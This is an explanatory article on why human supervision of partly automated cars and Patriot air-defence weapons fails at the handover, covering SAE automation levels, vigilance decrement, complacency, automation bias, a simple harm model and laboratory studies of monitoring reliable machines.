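# Human supervision of partly automated cars and air-defence weapons, and why it fails at the handover

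## What supervised automation means in cars and in weapons

In supervised automation, a machine does most of a job while a person watches, ready to correct its mistakes. Many new cars can steer and keep their distance from the traffic ahead while the driver watches the road. Some air-defence weapons work in a similar way. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and incoming missiles, can pick out a target and fire at it while its crew watches. People use these machines because they are usually right, but someone has to supervise them because they occasionally make mistakes.

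The supervisor of a partly automated car or weapon may have nothing to do for long stretches, then have only seconds to see a problem, understand it and act. The time budget is the time between the first sign that a person must act and the last moment at which acting still helps. The catch rate is the share of the machine's dangerous errors that the supervisor corrects in time. Much of the argument about supervised automation is about how small the time budget can get before the catch rate falls sharply.

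### The levels of driving automation

The vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels according to whether the driver or the system does each part of the work. The three parts are steering, accelerating and braking; watching the road and responding to what happens on it; and the "fallback", which means taking over, or bringing the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

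| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, when asked |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
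| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions they can handle. A Level 4 system works under set conditions, such as within one mapped city centre, while a Level 5 system works wherever a competent person could drive.

For supervision, the important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the driver may have little to do with their hands and feet, but must watch the road throughout and is responsible for responding to hazards. A Level 2 system can recognise only some of the things that happen on a road, and it cannot warn the driver about a hazard it has not recognised. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, therefore states that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

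At Level 3 the system watches the road itself under set conditions, such as slow, dense motorway traffic, so the person in the driver's seat may look away. If the system meets something it cannot handle, it issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for what SAE International calls "at least several seconds", and the person must then take over. A plain-language chart from SAE International (2022) gives the Level 2 duty as "You must constantly supervise these support features" and the Level 3 duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive".

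The standard illustrates the difference with a telephone, which a person can hear ringing without having watched it. A Level 3 user has to be receptive in that sense, awake and able to respond when the alert sounds. A Level 2 driver has to keep watching and must not wait for an alert. Receptiveness extends a little beyond alerts. If a tyre bursts and the car lurches to the left, SAE International expects the Level 3 user to feel it and act, whether or not the system has issued an alert. It does not expect the user to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

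All of this describes what people are supposed to do, and whether they do it has to be established by observation. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user" under the standard, and a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. The manufacturer assigns the level based on design intent, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Because the level reflects design intent, a system designed for Level 4 keeps that label even while a test driver supervises it on public roads. The test driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 could therefore have a Level 2 driver's duties even though the car was not officially Level 2.

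The chair of the SAE committee told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that its members had tried to draw "a very bright line" between Levels 2 and 3, and that there was no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". The distinction is less obvious in the cars on sale, because several carmakers now offer Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Ford's version is BlueCruise, which the driver must still supervise constantly, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. To enforce this, the car has a driver monitoring system. Such systems use sensors to infer whether a driver is paying attention, either from the small forces that hands exert on the steering wheel or from a camera pointed at the face. In hands-free mode, the system has to rely on the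 camera alone.

Manufacturers have not moved steadily up the levels. Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026) notes that Audi introduced this feature years after giving up on Level 3. Volkswagen, by contrast, has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026).

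### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons instead describe a loop that runs from detecting a target through deciding what to do about it to firing, and they classify systems by where the person stands in relation to it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) defines these positions, drawing on more than 35 years' work on air-defence systems, much of it as a psychologist for the US Army. A person is in the loop when people make all or most of the decisions, so the machine acts only after someone approves or commands the action. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself and the person watches and steps in if necessary, which engineers also call supervisory control. Under full autonomy, the person is out of the loop and cannot intervene.

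Patriot offers both supervised arrangements. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

The two modes can use the same radar and missiles, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, an inattentive operator may let an enemy missile through. An operator who is inattentive in automatic mode may fail to stop a mistaken shot, which may hit an aircraft from their own side or an ally, as happened in Iraq in 2003. The military calls this fratricide. Which mode is more dangerous depends on which aircraft and missiles are in the sky.

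On paper, the step from automation that needs a person's approval to automation that acts unless a person vetoes it looks small. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto, then goes ahead. Muslim, Abe and colleagues tested the same two designs for cars in a driving simulator. One automated car overtook a traffic jam only if the driver pressed a button to approve, while another overtook unless the driver pressed a button within six seconds to abort.

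In these terms, a Level 2 driver is on the loop, because the car carries on, rightly or wrongly, unless the driver intervenes. Patriot's automatic mode is closer to Level 2 than to Level 3, because its operators must also find the machine's mistakes themselves. A Level 3 user is hardly on the loop until the alert sounds, and would be better described as "on call".

Official American definitions differ, which causes a fair amount of confusion. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. Patriot in automatic mode would thus count as autonomous for the Pentagon but only as on-the-loop for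 Hawley. American policy does not require a person in the loop, although Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite such a requirement. The 2012 version of the directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets in the local defence of manned bases and vehicles, where an attack might be too fast or too large to handle otherwise. Air defence is the obvious case. Automatic fire is attractive there because time is short, but for the same reason the supervisor has little time to stop it.

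A weapon's place on the scale depends on the orders for its use as well as its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but according to the company's chief executive, an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack, which puts a person in the loop. The classification also depends on which stage of the weapon's use is being described. *Principles into Practice* describes an air-to-air missile that guides itself after launch. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to fire but not for the missile's flight to the target.

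### Three ways in which control changes hands

In Sheridan's terms, as Hawley and colleagues explain them, a person and a computer share control when they handle different parts of a job at the same time, and trade control when one takes over from the other. Supervision involves both. A Level 2 driver is always sharing the driving with the car and must be ready to take over at any moment. The handover is the passing of control from machine to person, and it can happen in quite different ways.

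The great advantage of the Level 3 design is that the system alerts the driver when they need to take over, so they do not have to discover the problem themselves. Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Level 3 automated driving"), explains that this design assumes the driver will notice the request promptly, understand the situation and take over competently. If the driver misses the alert or hesitates, and the system then switches itself off on schedule, nobody and nothing is controlling the car. As a last resort, some cars stop in their lane with the hazard lights on. On a motorway, this is safer than continuing out of control, but still unsafe.

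In other cases, the person must notice the need to intervene without an alert, as a Level 2 driver or a Patriot crew in automatic mode must. The time budget then begins when the first sign of trouble appears, and the supervisor uses part of it noticing that something is wrong. People may also intervene when they don't need to. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene*, warn that Level 3 users who override the car on their own judgement, without a request from the system, could create a risk.

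Control can also pass by accident. A driver who brushes the brake pedal may switch off the cruise control without realising it, and for a moment neither the driver nor the car controls the speed. Control can pass accidentally from person to machine too. Hawley describes a Patriot commander who ordered launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode and the order caused it to fire.

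### Four names for failures of supervision

Psychologists have several terms for the ways supervisors fail. The terms describe different failures and suggest different remedies, though people often use them interchangeably.

Vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. A night guard looking at pictures of an empty car park is more likely to miss an intruder after an hour than in the first few minutes. Tedium is enough to cause this, whether or not the guard trusts a machine. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army could establish vigilance at the proper time in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

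Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Shoppers who have never found a mistake on a supermarket receipt stop reading their receipts in the same way. Because complacency comes from the machine's good record, a supervisor can be complacent while wide awake and five minutes into a shift. Accident investigators, including the NTSB, also use the term "overreliance", which is looser and covers complacency and much else.

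Automation bias means following a machine's output over other evidence, including evidence that the output is wrong. A familiar example is a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. A complacent supervisor has not looked at the evidence, whereas a biased one may have looked at it and still believed the machine. Making people look harder would therefore cure complacency but might do little for automation bias.

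Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about what the machine is doing or will do next. It can happen in many ways in cars. For example, the NTSB explains that if a driver using BlueCruise hands-free accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. The display shows a different icon, but a driver who misses the change will wrongly believe that hands-free driving is still allowed. Mode confusion is also a common cause of accidental transfers of control.

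### The "worst of both worlds"

Critics of supervised automation argue that it pairs a machine that is not good enough to leave alone with a person whom the machine has made too inattentive or too unpractised to take over when it fails. Hawley and colleagues identify two problems on the human side. People lose situation awareness, which is an up-to-date grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and the skills they no longer use decay.

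Evidence that people supervise badly does not by itself show that supervised automation is unsafe. A driver who catches only half of a car's dangerous errors still makes it safer than it would be unsupervised, and if the errors are rare, the driver and car together may be safer than the driver alone. Any judgement of safety therefore depends largely on whether supervised automation is compared with an unaided person, an unsupervised machine or some better division of the work.

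Several kinds of evidence are available on human supervision, and they have different weaknesses. Theory can be used to predict when a rarely needed supervisor is likely to fail, but not how often real ones do. Laboratory and simulator experiments can measure detection and reaction times under controlled conditions, but their subjects know that no lives are at risk. Investigations of crashes and mistaken shoot-downs reconstruct real failures in detail, but leave out the times when a supervisor stepped in and no harm followed. Data on large groups of drivers and cars can in principle be used to count both failures and successful interventions, provided that the automated and ordinary driving took place on comparable roads.

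## Why a supervisor who is seldom needed performs badly, in theory

The classic account of why supervisors fail is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on to deal with anything abnormal. Designers had automated these plants partly to depend less on people, but now depended on them for the hardest part of the job. Bainbridge, a psychologist, called such results ironies because they were the opposite of what the designers expected.

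### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support. Mostly they have to monitor the system and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. When experienced operators change the output level of an industrial plant, they make very few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Novices overshoot and overcorrect, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has long been watching a computer run the plant may perform like a novice when taking over. They may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. People also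 tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, and then need more skill than usual.

To work out a response to an unfamiliar fault, an operator also needs a general understanding of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by running it. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Something similar may happen on the roads, since most people who now supervise a Level 2 car learned to drive without one. The operator must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry must act on very little information. A driver can grasp a road far faster than an operator can grasp a refinery, but a Level 2 driver may have only a few seconds.

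Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A busy road gives a driver more to look at, so this figure may not apply to cars. Plant operators therefore need an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of an airliner that crashed at Detroit in 1987 because its flaps and slats were wrongly set for take-off. The crew relied on a warning system to catch such mistakes, but it did not work, and all but one of the people on board died.

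Automation can also hide a developing fault, because a controller that corrects for it keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot reached its limit, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Gradual decline under strain, which engineers often praise in people, makes a machine's failure harder to spot.

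Bainbridge saw an even more serious problem in how companies use computers. They install a computer because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check it. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This problem is much worse for Patriot operators, who see a distant aircraft only as data on a screen, than for drivers, who can see that the car is heading for a lorry without knowing how its software works.

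The last irony concerns training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice on the job, so the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone, may require the most spending on training. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper about professionals who work with AI, includes a formula for this effect. It assumes that people learn only when they work on a case in which the machine fails, and forget a little with every case they leave to the machine. To keep their skill constant, they must work on this share of all cases themselves:

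share = g / (f × r + g)

Here r is the machine's failure rate, f is the speed of learning and g is the speed of forgetting. If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, the share is 50% when the machine fails in one case in ten, 91% when it fails in one in a hundred, and 99% when it fails in one in a thousand.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that supervisors learn only from failures. If they learn even a tenth as much from checking a correct output as from dealing with a failure, the share in this example never exceeds 50%. Ordinary driving presumably maintains a person's ability to steer and brake, so the formula is a better guide to rarely used skills, such as controlling a skid or recognising a false radar track.

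### Why people stop checking

Bainbridge said less about why people stop checking a machine that they are able to check. Parasuraman and Manzey offered an explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the experimental evidence. On their account, people divide limited attention among competing tasks and give less of it to a machine that has always been right. Complacency therefore appears mainly when people have something else to do. Someone who only has to watch is more likely to suffer from the vigilance decrement.

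Each time a person skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one seems more reasonable. An obvious failure makes people check more again, but such failures are rare in a highly reliable machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. Since such a simple model can reproduce the effect, there is less reason to blame complacency on laziness or bad character.

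Parasuraman and Manzey extended the account to automation bias, which they attributed to people not taking in contrary evidence once they have accepted the machine's answer. In the studies they reviewed, experts as well as novices were prone to both problems, and simple practice or instructions did not get rid of them.

Checking a reliable machine less can be reasonable. Someone who checks a machine that errs once in 10,000 cases as carefully as one that errs once in 100 may be neglecting more useful work. Calling a supervisor complacent therefore only makes sense if there is some standard for how much checking is enough. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort between doing each task well and doing more tasks. A better machine improves their joint performance when the worker knows how good it is, but over some range makes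 it worse when the worker overrates the machine. The model is about office work rather than safety, but it suggests that misplaced trust does more damage than reduced effort itself.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion by studying pay. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the machine becomes more reliable. If a machine errs in one task in 100, a perfect checker can improve at most one result in 100, and if it errs in one in 10,000, at most one in 10,000. An employer who pays only for correct results must therefore offer a bonus 100 times as large in the second case to make the same effort worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that, under such contracts, the cost of sustaining any effort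 grows without limit as the machine approaches perfection. Drivers are not paid to watch their own cars, but they risk their lives if they don't. Since what they stand to lose does not grow as the car improves, the expected benefit of watching any given mile falls.

### Out of the loop

The attentional account suggests that people who keep watching should do fairly well. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies situation awareness, is more pessimistic about them because, in her out-of-the-loop account, people lose track of a situation partly when they stop acting on it. A driver steering a car keeps predicting what it will do and checking the prediction against what happens. A passenger has much the same view of the road but doesn't need to do this, and often couldn't say afterwards which lane the car was in.

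In 1995 Endsley and Kiris published an experiment in which a computer took over the decisions in a navigation task and then failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The researchers thought the switch from active to passive processing most likely caused the loss of awareness. Kaber and Endsley later listed declining vigilance, complacency and the decay of manual skill as further consequences of being out of the loop. These all matter more when the machine fails than in normal operation.

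In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) restates what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Her analysis of 37 studies also found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were when tested. A driver may therefore lose track of the traffic without realising it, and so have no reason to look harder.

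If the trouble is that drivers look away, a monitoring camera that makes them look back at the road should solve much of it, but if passive watching is itself the problem, a driver can watch the road and still respond slowly. Kaber and Endsley's remedy was to keep people doing part of the work. They had thirty students clear moving targets from a screen with ten levels of computer help. The students dealt with the most targets when they chose what to do and the computer helped carry it out. Level 1 cars, in which the driver still steers or controls the speed, divide the work in a somewhat similar way.

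A lecture published by NASA is more hopeful. It accepts that more automation brings greater benefits when the machine works and greater problems when it fails, but proposes to reduce the problems by making the machine's workings more visible. But Bainbridge had already pointed out that if the computer hardly ever fails, operators will not watch the display that shows what it is doing.

All these accounts predict that the catch rate will fall as the machine improves, but none can predict by how much. Accident records are little help. Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand their automation, or fewer than one a year. That total leaves out any accidents the automation prevented.

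### A model of the remaining harm

Some simple algebra makes it easier to see what follows if the catch rate does fall. Let m be the number of dangerous errors that the machine makes per hour, counting only those that would cause harm if nobody stepped in. Let c be the catch rate. Supervisors can also cause harm themselves, for example by swerving to avoid something that the car was already handling safely, or by vetoing a shot at a real incoming missile. Let w be the rate of such harm per hour. The harm that remains is then:

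residual harm = m(1 − c) + w

We can compare this with h, the harm per hour when a person does the job unaided, and with m, the harm per hour when the machine runs unsupervised. People who complain about supervised automation may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Charge | Condition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The pair is worse than promised | c is lower than designers or regulators assumed | The measured catch rate and the assumed one |
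| The pair is worse than manual control | m(1 − c) + w > h | Harm rates with and without the machine, under comparable conditions |
| The pair is worse than the machine alone | w > mc | The harm that supervisors cause and the harm that they prevent |

The claim that the human and machine together perform worse than promised is the easiest to prove, but proving it does not establish either of the others. If a carmaker's safety case assumes that drivers will catch every error, a few well-investigated crashes are enough to refute it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors.

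Total harm is enough to show that the pair is worse than manual control, without separate values for m, c and w. But it is hard to find comparable manual driving, with similar drivers on similar roads. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload.

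The pair is worse than the machine alone when m(1 − c) + w > m, which simplifies to w > mc. A supervisor who sleeps through the whole journey has a catch rate of zero but also causes no harm, so the pair is exactly as safe as the machine. Inattention therefore cannot make the pair worse than the machine unless the supervisor also does something harmful. The charge that a supervisor makes things worse is also the hardest to test, because someone has to judge what would have happened without each successful intervention.

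Taken literally, "worst of both worlds" means the pair is worse than manual control and worse than the machine alone, so both m(1 − c) + w > h and w > mc must hold. This can happen in principle. In *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, Zanardelli (2025) ran simulations in which a person and a machine together sometimes did worse than either would alone, and sometimes better. However, he measured economic value after costs, so a pair can do worse simply because employing both costs more, without being any more dangerous.

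### When a better machine causes more harm

Suppose supervisors never cause harm, so w is zero, and a machine makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours. A supervisor who is often needed catches 99% of such errors, leaving one harmful event in 100,000 hours. Engineers then improve the machine until it makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours. The supervisor, now rarely needed, catches only half of them. Harm rises to one event in 20,000 hours, five times the old rate, even though the machine makes a tenth as many dangerous errors.

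The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows how far the catch rate must fall for this to happen. When errors become ten times rarer, harm rises only if the share that the supervisor misses grows more than tenfold. Here that means from 1% to more than 10%, so a supervisor who still caught 95% of errors would leave people safer than before. If the supervisor had already been missing 20%, that share could not grow tenfold, so making errors ten times rarer would have to reduce harm. The paradox is therefore mainly a risk for systems whose supervisors used to be very good at catching errors.

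The example also shows why the charges need to be kept apart. Suppose an unaided person would cause one harmful event in 50,000 hours. The original pair caused harmful events at half that rate, and the pair with the improved machine causes them at two and a half times that rate. The new pair is therefore worse than manual control, but removing the supervisor because they miss half the errors would double the harm.

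This changes once supervisors cause some harm themselves. With the improved machine, they would do more harm than good if they caused more than one harmful event in 20,000 hours. If the machine improved another hundredfold and they still caught half its errors, that threshold would fall to one in two million hours. So if the machine gets good enough, even rare mistakes by the supervisor can make it safer to let the machine run alone.

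The model measures harm per hour, so it doesn't account for how many hours people use the machine. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. A car that made each hour of driving safer could likewise increase deaths if it led people to drive far more.

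### Safeguards that designers remove

The value of m depends on the machine, but also on how much its designers expect of the supervisor. If they believe that an attentive person will catch the errors, they may leave out an automatic safeguard or switch it off, as Uber did with the built-in emergency braking of its test cars. The machine then leaves more errors uncorrected.

Suppose an emergency brake would have stopped 80% of the errors. Removing it makes m five times as large, and the supervisor must catch 80% of this larger number just to make the car as safe as it would have been with the brake and no supervisor. In general, a supervisor who replaces a safeguard must have a catch rate at least as high as the safeguard's. Designers sometimes have good reasons to remove a safeguard, since a brake that triggers unnecessarily can also cause crashes. But the supervisor will then appear more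 valuable than they are, because the comparison is with a machine whose safeguard the designers have removed.

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert seminar, similarly describes human oversight as interdependent with other ways of reducing risk. Bainbridge was stricter about failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. She argued that these need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

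### Where the model breaks down

The catch rate is an average over errors that are not equally easy to catch. A machine might make ten dangerous errors in 10,000 hours, nine that develop slowly and are always caught by the supervisor, and one that is too sudden for anybody to catch. The catch rate is then 90%. If engineers fix the nine slow errors, it falls to zero, although the supervisor is just as alert and the amount of harm is the same. A falling catch rate is therefore poor evidence of complacency unless the errors have stayed equally easy to catch. Likewise, designers can raise the catch rate by making errors more predictable. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that a machine with known weak spots is easier to supervise than one that is equally reliable at everything, because people know when to pay attention.

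The catch rate also can't be estimated from how well people notice hazards in general, because it depends on whether the person and the AI miss the same ones. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), which argues for pairing people with imperfect AI, gives the example of a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 6% of hazards. If the AI misses everything that the person misses, the figure is 20%, and the AI's help adds nothing. Low sun can blind a driver and a camera at the same moment, but some software fails to recognise things that any attentive driver would see, such as a parked fire engine.

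With weapons, the harms also differ in kind. A Patriot crew that stops every shot will prevent mistaken ones but let enemy missiles through. Adding the two harms together requires judging how many lives each puts at risk, which depends on the battle.

The comparison with an unsupervised machine may be meaningless for a system not designed to run alone. A Level 2 car may not respond to red lights, so without a driver it might crash within minutes. Its m is very large, and almost any driver who is awake will prevent more harm than they cause. Showing that the car is safer with a driver than without one therefore proves very little. The useful comparison is with the same person driving the same car by hand, with its automatic emergency braking left on. Patriot can fire without supervision, but its commanders can also choose semi-automatic mode or order their crews to hold fire, so they need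 to compare the automatic mode with those alternatives as well.

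## Laboratory experiments on watching a reliable machine

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a patrol went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter about tank crews. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why in 1943, and his experiments, published from 1948 onwards, started the laboratory study of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

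### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in the laboratory, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His participants watched a pointer on a blank dial move 0.3 inches every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it moved twice as far, and they had to report each double jump. These jumps are easy to see when expected, so a miss reflects a lapse of attention more than poor eyesight.

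In a two-hour session, detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Shalev describes several variations in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Another group, who had to listen for a telephone message while they watched, did worse overall but improved sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Mackworth told a third group that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but this made no difference.

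Later researchers have repeated the basic finding many times, but the fall in detection is often modest. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces typical curves from three laboratories. In one, detection falls from about 85% of signals to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to just above 50%. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss of attention was small and that nearly all of it occurred in about the first 35 minutes. He harshly criticized most of the studies for giving people hardly any practice. Few had established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so some people did better during the watch than in the test meant to show their best.

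### Constant and variable reliability

Mackworth's participants had no automatic system to trust, so researchers had to add one to study complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks, while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed.

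*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with this design more fully. Twenty-four adults completed twelve ten-minute blocks, each with 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected 14 of them in every block for some participants, nine in every block for others, and alternated between 14 and nine from block to block for the rest. When the automation missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the wandering pointer and press a key. The researchers told everyone that the automation was imperfect, but also to focus on the other two tasks.

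People whose machine varied were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while those whose machine was consistent caught far fewer. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review gives averages of 82% and 33%. The researchers suspected that people who meet a machine that behaves the same way every time form a fixed view of it early and stop questioning it. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The people used to a consistent machine improved but still did not catch up with the others.

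Whether the consistent machine caught 14 malfunctions in 16 or only nine made no significant difference. This result counts against the simple theory that people check less as a machine gets better, although it may only mean that both versions were too unreliable to show the effect. It also rules out the idea that the variable group did better just because they had more failures to practise on.

The averages also give a rough estimate of the share of malfunctions that person and machine together missed. The better of the two consistent machines left 12.5% of malfunctions to a person who missed 67% of them, so about 8% went uncorrected. The variable machine left 28% to a person, but that person was paying attention and missed only 18% of those, so about 5% went uncorrected.

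When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account of complacency. But failures in these experiments were frequent. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with only one failure in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss it if they were doing several tasks at once rather than a single simple one, or if it came late in the session rather than early. A rare failure can therefore reveal both complacency and the vigilance decrement.

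### What changes as machines do more

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on what happens as a machine takes over more of a job. The stages of a job were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation counted as greater if it did more of a given stage or reached later stages. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about what was happening and performed worse after a failure. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action.

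These averages do not tell a designer whether more automation is worthwhile, because that depends on how often the machine fails. A small improvement in every hour of normal running can outweigh a terrible response to a failure that happens once in ten years, unless that failure is catastrophic. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in reasonably complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection probably applies more to a Patriot battery, with its several operators, radar and communications, than to one driver in one car.

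*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment that divided a simulated attack much as an in-the-loop weapon does. A computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision on whether to release the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than when the computer did everything. The result supports leaving the last step to a person, at least as a way of keeping them alert, but it does not show that the person will reject a wrong identification.

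### Automation bias in identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested that question on the public in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Their survey experiment asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario. Respondents could change their answers after receiving suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their understanding of it. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the adviser's description made it sound competent or well tested.

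If the same pattern holds among soldiers, a short introduction to an AI system could make wary operators overconfident. But the experiment did not assign people their knowledge of AI at random, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways, such as education or interest in technology. Respondents also completed a survey, with no aircraft approaching and no commander to answer to. The study is better evidence about who tends to follow a machine's advice than about how often a trained crew would follow it when it is wrong.

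### Watching a simulated road

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, ran a vigilance experiment in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while participants watched for hazards that its automation might miss, namely vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions. By the end of the drive, participants were detecting 30% fewer hazards and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

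If drivers caught 90% of hazards at first, a 30% fall in detection would leave them catching 63%, so they would miss 37% instead of 10%, nearly four times as many. A follow-up study led to the same complaint. Greenlee said in Rice University's *Warning* (2019) that drivers have to stay alert until automated systems are completely reliable, but that the research "clearly shows that is not happening, and gets worse as time passes".

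People steering for themselves also get tired, so a decline between the start and end of a drive does not show that automation caused it. Driving also resembles Mackworth's clock test more on some roads than on others. Hemmerich and colleagues use "vigilance" for low-intensity watching, such as driving on a long, straight, almost empty motorway, and contrast it with the constant attention needed in a city at rush hour. The simulator result should apply best to motorways, where drivers are also most likely to use Level 2 systems.

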